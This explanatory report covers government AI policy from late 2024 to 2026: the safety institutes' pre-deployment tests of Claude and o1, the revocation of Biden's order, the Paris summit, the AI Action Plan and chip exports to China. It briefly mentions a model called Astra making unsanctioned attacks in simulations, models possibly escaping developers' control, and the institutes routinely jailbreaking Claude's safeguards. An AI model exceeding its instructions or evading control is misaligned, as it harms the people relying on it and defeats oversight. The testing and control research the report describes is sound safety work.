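The American and British institutes had also been testing unreleased models. Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* on 18 December. Both companies received the institutes' initial findings before releasing their models.

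Each institute ran its own tests and compared findings with the other. Staff began with a set of practice tasks, fixed any prompts or software that were holding the model back, and then ran the full evaluation. For practical tasks, they turned the model into an agent. A program described the task and the available tools, ran the model's proposed command on an isolated virtual computer, and returned the result so the model could choose its next step. In the hacking tasks, the model had to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. The institutes counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because an attacker can usually see whether an attempt has worked and try again.

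| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best model compared with Claude | o1 | Best model compared with o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking, technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
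| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

An apprentice on the British scale has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. In the machine-learning test, 0% means no improvement and 100% means the most improvement humans had achieved.

Most of the differences are too small to mean much. The upgraded Claude scored 36% on the British apprentice tasks in the November report but 46% in the o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), where it was a comparison model. The first figure covers 14 tasks and the second 13, so a single extra success could account for the change from 5 out of 14 to 6 out of 13.

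The evidence is better for o1's lead on the American hacking challenges, where it solved 18 of the 40 and the best comparison model solved 14. Each score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which would normally make the gap unconvincing, but all the models attempted the same challenges. o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them solved.

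The American institute tested Claude's biology skills with 1,166 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, DNA and protein sequences, cloning, and the figures and tables in research papers. Claude did worse than human experts on most of these subjects, matched them on tables, and slightly outperformed them on sequences when it could use specialist software. Testing a model without tools can therefore easily underestimate what a user could do with it. The questions covered ordinary research skills, and the institute did not test knowledge of biological weapons.

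The US institute got past Claude's safeguards in most cases using jailbreaks that were already public. The UK institute, which also had private methods, could "routinely" circumvent the safeguards. Both institutes pointed out that other models had the same weakness and that developers have other ways to prevent misuse.

The institutes published no safeguard tests for o1. OpenAI had given them an early version that lacked some of the protections planned for release and often had trouble using software tools. The institutes adapted their agents to help it recover from errors, but the British institute still could not say how capable o1 might be at its best. The low scores in software engineering may therefore reflect the limitations of the early version as much as those of the product OpenAI sold. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency reviewed o1's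 hacking attempts for the American institute, an early example of the cooperation the taskforce was meant to organise.

Later models have far exceeded these results. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, and by April 2026 GPT-5.5 could solve most of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks.

### What the analysts wanted settled

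Before the meeting, outside analysts had urged the members to decide how the Network would work. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described it as more of a gathering than an organisation, with no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. The paper proposed a small secretariat with permanent British and American staff and a few rotating places for other members. CSIS recommended meeting about every six months and giving more say to the members that contributed most.

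Adan and colleagues thought the Network should first seek agreement on what a company's safety framework should contain. Of the 16 companies that had promised in Seoul to publish one, they knew of only three that had: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They also wanted formal channels for sharing information, but advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models. Companies might refuse to cooperate with one institute if nine others would see the results, and findings about cyberattacks could be too sensitive to pass between governments that do not already share intelligence.

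They proposed three tiers of membership, partly as a way to deal with China. Established institutes would have full votes, countries with newer programmes would join working groups, and companies, universities and other outsiders could observe. The Chinese government might join the working groups, or individual Chinese scientists and research centres could observe. The main objection to including China is that it could use what it learned about testing to build stronger systems. But the drawbacks of leaving it out were growing. TIME noted that on the day the meeting opened, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a reasoning model thought to be the first to rival OpenAI's. A day earlier, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI at least as capable as humans in every field.

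The members settled some of this by making the United States the first chair, choosing their areas of work and producing a research agenda, though only for synthetic content. None of the documents they released that week creates a secretariat or a shared budget, or explains how to vote, admit a country or replace the chair. NIST listed governance and the frequency of meetings among the subjects still to be discussed. With an American chair, and British and American officials doing most of the administrative work, the Network was badly exposed to a change of policy in Washington.

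### Waiting for the new administration

Few speakers mentioned Trump in the opening session, although his return was on many people's minds. His campaign platform had promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order on AI, but he had not explained which parts he disliked or what he would do with the institute. His transition team did not answer O'Brien and Ortutay's questions.

Some participants and observers expected continuity. Heather West of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, saw "no reason to believe that we'll be doing a 180" on the institute's work. In his first term, Trump had signed orders promoting AI research and trustworthy AI in government, and Biden had kept those policies. The organisers played video messages from both parties, and in one the Republican senator Todd Young called global collaboration "essential". Industry groups were still pressing Congress to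 preserve the institute. But Trump's first term had ended almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, so it was a weak guide to how he would treat an industry that had since become far more valuable.

Elon Musk's influence was hard to predict. He had often warned that AI could threaten human life, and the Chronicle suggested he might persuade Trump to stay involved internationally. But he owned an AI company, was suing OpenAI, and was about to lead a commission on cutting government costs.

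Others feared that the United States would act alone. Trump had withdrawn from international agreements on climate and nuclear weapons in his first term, and he had repeatedly said that his priority for AI was staying ahead of China. That aim had support in both parties. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, said in a video message that he wanted to make sure the Chinese Communist Party did not write the rules for AI. Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, was already preparing the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, where she wanted to present safety as a way to build confidence so that more people would adopt AI. When asked whether the Americans might pull out, she replied that everyone needed to be at the table, "and so everyone will be invited".

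## The 2023 order is revoked and the Paris summit changes course, January to February 2025

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Donald Trump first promised to cancel Biden's order, which was less than two months old. Lovelace (2024) reported that Trump said he would do so on "Day One" and would also ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican Party adopted the promise in its July 2024 platform, saying that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Republicans said they would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", but did not explain what that meant for testing or reporting.

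Some supporters of repeal objected mainly to Biden's method. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at a free-market think tank, argued that the White House should not have tried to make AI law "by executive decree", according to the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. Other conservatives called the order an abuse of the Defense Production Act. Someone who held either view could still have supported the same requirements if Congress had passed them.

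The claim about innovation is harder to judge, because the order's reporting duty bound only the few companies with the largest models and computing clusters. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but the agencies had started to act on those instructions. By July 2024, according to Defense One (2024), the order had led to guidance on safeguards for the government's own high-risk uses of AI, such as decisions about benefits, and to a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements in health programmes to AI systems. Opponents who feared a growing body of rules could cite both.

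### Two orders in four days

Trump kept the promise on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), cancels 78 orders and memoranda from the Biden years, including the AI order, which is listed 59th. In the opening section, Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but gives no reason specific to AI. He also told two policy directors to review everything the government had done under the cancelled orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

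Three days later he signed an order about AI alone. Executive Order 14179, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It also calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It refers to safety only when it cites the title of Biden's order.

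Trump's first order had already revoked Biden's, as he confirmed in a letter to Congress in March, although the White House announced that the second had done so. The second order required his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to immediately begin reviewing all policies, regulations and other actions taken under the 2023 order, and to identify any that were, or might be, obstacles to the new policy. The relevant agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so. If they could not do this immediately, they had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed in the meantime.

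A measure only had to be a possible obstacle to go on the list. But agencies could act only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", which protects final regulations better than guidance. An agency can usually withdraw guidance with a memo, but to repeal a final regulation it normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons that will stand up in court.

Trump gave the budget office 60 days, until 24 March, to revise two memos on how federal agencies govern and buy AI. He gave the three advisers 180 days, until 22 July, to write an action plan for achieving the new policy. He set no end date for the review.

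The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) explained the repeal in stronger terms than either order. It accused Biden of imposing "onerous and unnecessary government control" on AI development and argued that his requirements would stifle private innovation and threaten American leadership, but it did not identify a requirement that had done so. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the second order also does not name any existing policy that was holding AI back; the administration had decided to repeal Biden's order before looking for such obstacles.

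### What ended and what stayed

| Measure | Basis | Position after the two orders |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports on large training runs, test results and computing clusters | The 2023 order, using the Defense Production Act | Ended on 20 January |
| Memos on federal agencies' own use of AI | Budget office guidance | In force, with revision due by 24 March |
| Rule on AI and discrimination in health programmes | Final regulation | In force, but subject to the review |
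| NIST's guidance on AI risk and testing | Voluntary | Still available, but subject to the review where NIST wrote it under the 2023 order |
| US AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department decision | Still open, with no statute to protect it |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with the institute | Still in place |

The revocation immediately ended the reporting duty, the only part of the 2023 order that required frontier developers to give the government information. The Commerce Department had proposed more detailed reporting rules in September 2024, but the order they were meant to carry out was no longer in force. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could use it again to impose the duty.

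The part of the order on foreign customers of American cloud companies relied on emergency powers. Biden had used his order to amend a 2015 order in which President Barack Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. Trump removed Biden's instructions but told Congress in his letter that the emergency "remains in effect", which left him a legal basis to issue new ones.

Work that agencies had finished under the order survived the revocation. Companies could still use NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risk, for example. But Biden's plan to turn suitable parts of that guidance into binding rules for critical infrastructure no longer had the support of a presidential order.

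The US AI Safety Institute survived because Biden's order had not created it, and the Commerce Department could keep it for other purposes. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on the order either. But officials had lost their legal means of learning about other developers' models before release if those developers chose not to cooperate. The institute was also vulnerable because much of its work fell within the review, and the Commerce Department could reorganise or close it without asking Congress.

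Trump did not immediately revoke all of Biden's AI policies. On 14 January 2025, in his last week in office, Biden signed an order on building infrastructure for AI. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, Trump left it in force until 23 July, when he replaced it with his own. The policy for building data centres therefore lasted months longer under Trump than the 2023 order's policy for reporting on AI models.

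### From safety to action in Paris

The new administration explained its policy to other governments at the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French hosts had planned the summit's change of emphasis before Trump took office. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* describes it as a deliberate move from safety to adoption, with a programme about investment, culture, the environment and access to AI in poorer countries. It was also much larger than the Bletchley Park summit, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Its size helped France attract investors but made agreement harder.

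Yoshua Bengio's international scientific report on advanced AI came out shortly before the summit, and many of the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had done so by then. But CSIS notes that none of them presented its framework at the summit. They presented new products instead. Most of the discussion about losing control of advanced AI took place at side events, of which there were around 100.

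### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance spoke for about 15 minutes on the summit's second day. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and made four main points (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). The administration would keep American AI the "gold standard" and make the United States the partner of choice for other countries. It would oppose excessive regulation, which could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". It would also keep American AI free of ideological bias and censorship, and use AI to create jobs and raise wages.

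Vance's line that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" drew the most attention. He wanted governments to concentrate on building power plants and chip factories. As evidence that light regulation worked, he cited an estimate of $700 billion in worldwide AI spending in 2028, more than half of it probably in the United States. The estimate supports his general case for an open market better than it supports the repeal of Biden's order, which had been in force for almost 15 months. Vance did not point to any investment the order had driven away. A defender of the repeal could answer that the costs of regulation build up slowly, and that the order's most ambitious plans had not yet affected companies.

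Vance also argued that the people asking for safety rules were very often companies that already dominated the market, so politicians should ask whether a rule would help the public or only the incumbent. This worry is reasonable, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over far more customers than a start-up can. But it is a poor argument against the reporting duty that Trump had just ended, because the graduate students and start-ups Vance said he wanted to protect could not afford to train models above its threshold.

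Three Oxford academics, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, agreed in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* that large companies might gain from rules that kept out competitors. But they argued that a government serious about fairness would also enforce competition law against those companies, and they doubted that the Trump administration would. They also doubted Vance's promises to workers, because making AI complement people's work instead of replacing it would take strong labour protections and incentives for the right kinds of products, and they saw no concrete commitments to either.

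Vance aimed much of the speech at Europe. He complained that the EU's rules on online content forced American companies to police "so-called misinformation", and that its privacy law burdened small firms with endless legal costs. He said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening restrictions on its technology companies. He also warned against deals with authoritarian regimes that export cheap technology. He did not name China, but Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, took the passage as a reference to it. The month before, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had made a new reasoning model freely available, and shares in the American chip company Nvidia had fallen by about 17%.

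Vance still promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities that threatened the public. Near the end of the speech, he added that safety concerns would not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters". Security threats from abroad clearly had a place in the new policy, but Vance left it unclear whether the government would still examine American models for dangers of their own.

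The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech for rejecting Europe's precautionary approach, under which a developer may have to show that a product is acceptable before selling it. R Street prefers "permissionless innovation", which lets developers go ahead without first showing this. The disagreement is largely about whether to prevent harms in advance or respond to them afterward. If a harm is limited and reversible, a government can wait for evidence and then act, which is less burdensome than restricting every product in advance. The case for testing frontier models before release depends on a few harms that no one could reverse, such as a biological attack carried out with a model's help.

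### The declaration and who signed it

The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists six priorities: widening access to AI; making it open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; encouraging innovation without letting a few companies dominate the market; steering its effects on work; making it environmentally sustainable; and coordinating international governance. The few concrete measures the signatories backed were a platform that nine countries had founded to support AI projects in the public interest, a planned observatory for AI's energy use, and a planned network of observatories to study its effects on jobs.

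On safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They did not mention the AI safety institutes, the Network or model testing, and they did not take up the shared risk thresholds planned in Seoul. The only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was AI's effect on the reliability of information, a much milder concern than the catastrophic harm described in the Bletchley Declaration.

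The version of the summit statement on the Canadian prime minister's website has 60 signatories: 58 countries, including China and India, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Other counts differ, partly because the French presidency's copy also includes organisations such as the United Nations and the AI company Hugging Face. That copy lists Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia. Eight of the Network's ten founding members signed. The United States and Britain, whose institutes had done the most to develop joint testing of unreleased models, did not.

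Reuters reported that the American government gave no immediate explanation for refusing to sign the declaration, and the Law Gazette reported that it declined to give one. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateral bodies and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This account is plausible, since Trump had attacked diversity and climate policies by name in the order that revoked Biden's. If it is right, the refusal is weak evidence of American views on testing, which the declaration did not mention.

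Britain's explanation for not signing the declaration did not convince everyone. A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of it but found too little "practical clarity" on global governance and not enough on the harder questions about national security. Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Five months later, a minister, Twycross (2025), gave the same explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords and said the government still intended to legislate on AI.

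The text partly supports this, because the signatories did not discuss cyberattacks or biological weapons, which took up much of the British institute's effort. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact warned that Britain was undercutting its credibility as a leader on safe AI.

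Many observers suspected that Britain was following Washington. Downing Street denied it, telling the BBC that the decision was "about our own national interest". The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal partly because it would preserve opportunities to work with American partners. Tasioulas and colleagues saw in it both a strategic alignment with the United States and an older British preference for less precautionary rules than the EU's. It is unclear from the public statements how much each motive counted. Britain said the declaration was too weak on security, whereas Vance had complained about too much regulation.

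### Europe's own turn towards investment

French and EU leaders also wanted faster development and simpler rules. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France over the coming years. According to Firstpost's *President Macron reveals private sector investment of 109 billion euros* (2025), this included €20 billion that the Canadian investor Brookfield intended to spend and financing from the United Arab Emirates that might reach €50 billion. Almost two-thirds of the total depended on planned funding from these two foreign sources.

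Macron compared his plans to the rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral, which France completed in five years after the 2019 fire. "You decide, you streamline all the procedures, somebody is in charge," DW quotes him as saying. The Gulf Times reported that he would take the same approach to data centres and to approving AI products for sale, because Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world". GZERO Media traces France's more business-friendly position back to late 2023, so Trump's election added to the pressure but cannot have caused the shift.

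In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), European Commission president von der Leyen credited the earlier summits with laying the groundwork for safety and called action "exactly what we need right now". She announced that the EU would add €50 billion to the €150 billion that private investors and companies had pledged for AI in Europe. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the €200 billion total included €20 billion for "gigafactories", the very large computing centres needed to train the most complex models.

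Neither Macron nor von der Leyen went as far as Vance. In his closing speech, Macron defended regulation, saying people would reject AI they could not trust. Von der Leyen, who spoke after Vance had left, promised to cut red tape but also defended the AI Act, which gives companies one set of safety rules instead of 27 national ones. The EU kept its binding law while looking for ways to simplify its rules, whereas the United States had just dropped its only binding federal requirement aimed at frontier models.

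### The reaction from safety researchers

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found the declaration so vague that it urged countries not to sign. CSIS reports that many civil society groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed. Models had become much more capable since then, and the groups thought leaders should have been discussing safeguards rather than how to speed up.

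Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the change these critics regretted, because they thought earlier summits had concentrated too much on existential threats and that the Paris declaration was closer to common concerns about human rights, inclusion, the environment and jobs. Yet they too called the summit a missed opportunity, because the leading democracies had failed to agree on how to regulate AI. The signatories could have adopted the broader agenda and still added a sentence asking for progress on the Seoul thresholds. The priorities they did adopt came with few obligations.

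India agreed to host the next summit, though some European officials told CSIS they were thinking of asking to end the series. Rumours also spread in Paris that the American institute would soon drop the word "safety" from its name, and the British institute dropped it from its own within days.

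## The AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the arguments for acceleration

In January 2025, President Trump gave three advisers until 22 July to write a plan for American dominance in AI, and they published it on 23 July. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In its announcement, the White House (2025) said the plan contained more than 90 federal actions. These were recommendations to government agencies, so the plan changed no law and gave no agency new money.

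The plan's introduction was signed by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, then both secretary of state and national security adviser. They wrote that "the AI race is America's to win" and compared it to the space race. They called Biden's AI policies "dangerous" and wanted allies to build on American technology. They also promised to keep criminals and rivals from stealing or misusing advanced AI, and to watch for unforeseen risks.

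Kratsios's office developed the plan, and Dean Ball, an adviser there, was its main staff drafter, according to Wikipedia's article *AI Action Plan*. The office drew on more than 10,000 public comments. *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosted, was one of the hosts of the launch event.

Trump signed three orders the same day. One sped up permits for large data centres and replaced Biden's order on AI infrastructure. Another told agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. The third, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), made it policy to spread American AI and American standards around the world. It set up a Commerce Department programme to help companies sell complete AI packages abroad. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of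 American AI Technologies* (2025), a package would include hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications for fields such as health care and farming.

### Deregulation, construction and safety

The plan removes some rules and adds a few. It also includes a good deal of safety work that the administration described as security, reliability or science.

| Effect | Innovation | Infrastructure | Diplomacy and security |
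|---|---|---|---|
| Removes or resists rules | Repeal of federal rules that hinder AI; review of past consumer protection cases; less federal AI money for states with burdensome AI laws | Lighter environmental review for data centres; fewer conditions on chip subsidies | Opposition to burdensome international codes |
| Builds capacity | Computing power for researchers; scientific datasets; automated laboratories; retraining for workers | A larger power grid; federal land for data centres; training for electricians and technicians | Export packages for allies |
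| Reduces risks | Research on interpretability, control and robustness; better evaluations; help for developers against theft | Data centres that can resist foreign states; sharing of threat information; plans for AI incidents | Evaluation of frontier models for national security risks; screening of DNA orders |
| Adds requirements | Political neutrality in models that agencies buy | No technology from adversaries in AI infrastructure | New export controls on parts of chipmaking machines; mandatory DNA screening for federally funded researchers |

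The research programme covers three problems. Interpretability researchers try to explain why a model produces a particular output. Control researchers look for ways to prevent damage by a model that its developers cannot fully trust. Robustness researchers try to keep a model working properly when it is given inputs designed to make it fail. Kratsios and his colleagues justified the programme by military need, since commanders cannot rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. A safety researcher could have asked for the same programme for different reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation described this research as central to the plan and noted that many other provisions also had bipartisan support.

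The plan recommends that the US testing centre, in partnership with developers, lead evaluations of how useful frontier models are for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It does not recommend testing whether an American model might escape its developers' control, one of the dangers that had worried governments at Bletchley Park. It also does not require developers to test a model or tell the government about it.

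The plan's biosecurity measures are firmer. Laboratories can order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone who had learned from an AI model how to make a pathogen might try to do the same. The plan would require every research institution with federal funding to use suppliers that screen the ordered sequences and the customers. It calls for enforcing this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", and for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. The requirement would not cover buyers without federal funding, but a supplier that had adopted the checks for its other customers might apply them to these buyers too.

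### A lead over China

The case for acceleration rests mainly on competition. In the plan's introduction, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would "set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. Later chapters discuss China's growing power grid, its influence in international bodies and its access to chips, though the introduction does not name China. The R Street Institute praised the plan on these grounds in *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*.

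This argument is serious because AI is useful for hacking. If a rival government can find flaws in American software faster than American defenders can fix them, it gains an advantage before any war begins. The American and British institutes were concerned enough about Chinese models to jointly assess Kimi K3's hacking abilities in July 2026.

But the comparison with the space race is misleading, because the race to the moon had an agreed finishing line and the advisers did not define one for AI. A lead gives a country time to prepare for dangerous capabilities, but only if its officials find out about them and act. The plan partly reflects this. It describes the risks in American frontier models as a likely preview of what adversaries will have later, which is a good reason to examine the American models first.

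The country that leads in AI also encounters some dangers first, such as Astra's hacking ability and its unsanctioned attacks in the British institute's simulations. Staying ahead of China does not prevent an American model from exceeding its instructions or a criminal from using one.

It is also unclear whether safety measures reduce the US lead by much. The two institutes tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 without stopping the launch. The plan says that slow adoption by large organisations holds AI back more than any shortage of models does. The causes it lists include complex regulation, distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk, so good standards could help the United States compete. Rivalry with China is a much stronger argument for building power plants and protecting laboratories from spies than for knowing less about American models.

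### Rules and the largest companies

The advisers argued for deregulation by quoting Vance's claim in Paris that onerous rules would "unfairly benefit incumbents". The risk of favoring incumbents is greatest with a broad rule, such as one requiring every business that uses AI in hiring to commission an annual audit.

Safety rules are a much smaller obstacle when they apply only to the largest developers, as Biden's reporting duty did. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency report that five major technology companies made more than $400 billion in capital investments in 2025. The agency expected this to rise another 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion. Even expensive safety tests would be a minor obstacle compared with the cost of competing at that scale.

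The plan treats access to computing power as a barrier. It notes that the largest cloud companies often require long contracts, which most academics and many start-ups cannot afford. It proposes a market in which they could buy computing power more flexibly, along with more shared resources for researchers and support for open models, which anyone can download and modify. Small developers would probably gain more from these measures than from the end of the reporting duty.

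Removing rules can also help incumbents. Under the heading "A Gift to Big Tech?", Georgetown Law observed that a substantial portion of the plan addresses the concerns of major AI developers. One example is the review of cases at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. *Does Trump's AI Action Plan Handcuff the FTC and Antitrust Enforcement?* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2025) warns that the review could undo both consumer protections and measures against anti-competitive behaviour. That could weaken one of the agencies able to stop a dominant company from shutting out the challengers the policy is meant to help.

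### Speculative harms and existing law

Supporters of acceleration also argue that governments should not write rules for dangers that may never appear, and that existing laws already cover most of the real ones. Fraud, for example, is illegal with or without AI. The advisers thought AI was too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and suggested that regulators use evaluations to apply existing law to AI systems. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the plan, preferred to manage risks "where they exist" through information sharing, oversight and research.

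Waiting lets officials write rules for problems they have seen. Lawmakers in 2023 could easily have chosen the wrong test or threshold, and a statute is hard to correct. But waiting works only if people collect evidence and enforce existing law in the meantime.

The administration undermined its own argument on enforcement, because an FTC with fewer AI cases and less independence is a poorer substitute for new legislation. The plan directed the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden and, where appropriate, to seek changes to final orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". Sokler and colleagues point out that many had expected the FTC to become a main federal enforcer for AI under its existing powers. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, added that presidents had not traditionally controlled the commission directly, whereas Trump claimed the power to dismiss its members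 at will.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) rejected the idea that the harms were speculative and accused the administration of ignoring well-documented damage to people and the environment. The plan concedes the point for malicious deepfakes (fake recordings, videos or photos made with AI), which it calls a risk that many Americans already recognise. Trump and the advisers evidently thought existing law was not enough to deal with them. Trump had signed a new law against sexually explicit deepfakes made without consent, and the advisers wanted further action to protect courts from fake evidence.

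Catastrophic harms are harder to judge because no one wants to wait for one to happen. By 2026, however, testers could measure some of the abilities that might lead to such harms. GPT-5.5 completed the British institute's simulated network attack, which GPT-5.4 had never done. The result could not prove that a real attack would work, but it showed that testers could detect a dangerous ability as it developed. A duty to test and report would have been a modest response, similar to the DNA checks that the administration wanted to enforce before anyone had used a model to cause an epidemic.

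### Safety and censorship

Trump and Vance had both linked AI safety policy to censorship. In response, the plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guidance on AI risk. It also directed the government to contract only with developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

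The complaint had some basis, because Biden's order covered civil rights as well as weapons risks, and the British institute's first remit included disinformation and discrimination. People disagree about what counts as misinformation, so a government that asks developers to reduce it may influence which opinions a model expresses. An institute can test whether models help people make biological weapons without taking a position on misinformation, and it is likely to keep wider support if it doesn't take one.

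The American institute had no power to remove anything from a model. Its main published tests before the change of president, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, covered hacking, biology and software, along with Claude's safeguards. They did not measure political opinions. Revoking Biden's order also ended the duty to report red-team results on weapons and self-replication, which had little to do with speech. Anyone worried about censorship could have asked to change NIST's guidance and keep the reporting duty.

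The plan also gives the government a new interest in the content of model outputs, because its contracting rule requires officials to decide whether a model is objective. A developer that wants federal business has a financial reason to satisfy them. A supporter could say that every customer may choose what to buy, and that developers can still sell different models to everyone else. That is a fair defence of ordinary purchasing standards, but it is less convincing when officials use the standard to reward their own view of a disputed subject. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the requirement could alienate Democrats concerned about misinformation and bias, and so deepen the partisan divide over AI.

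### Selling chips to the rival

Training and running frontier models takes large numbers of specialised chips, such as those of the American company Nvidia. In the plan, the administration called denying them to foreign adversaries "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". It proposed using location features on chips to check that they had not reached countries of concern, and closer monitoring where smuggling was likely. But by the time the plan came out, the administration had begun to reopen the Chinese market.

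The rules changed several times, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), ABC News and Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration requires licences to export certain advanced chips to China |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with licensing tiers for the whole world |
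| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts AI chip exports to China |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The administration assures Nvidia that it can resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to meet the export limits |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States |
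| January 2026 | The Commerce Department allows case-by-case review of licences for the H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | The department restricts remote access by Chinese companies and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited where American chips could go and controlled exports of certain models' weights (their parameters). Industry and allied governments protested. Dropping the rule fit the plan's aim of selling complete American systems to friendly countries. The advisers wrote that failing to meet those countries' demand would be an "unforced error" that would send them to America's rivals.

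Chip sales to China need a different defence, because China is the rival. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, offered one to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang 2026). He argued that the United States is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology, provided American customers get the best chips first and in the largest numbers. On this view, Chinese developers who depend on Nvidia have less reason to buy from domestic chipmakers. The administration kept Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced generation, back from these sales.

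Critics can answer that the same chips also help Chinese developers train better models now. Dependence gives Washington leverage only if it is willing to cut off supplies later, and Chinese companies can use the chips they have bought while they look for alternatives. Nvidia and the US government, which takes a quarter of the proceeds, also have a direct financial interest in the argument. ABC News describes the chips as scarce, so exports to China may compete with American orders for factory capacity.

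In November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the export control law to publish the licensing records for AI chips. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000, about 26%, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that they included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD.

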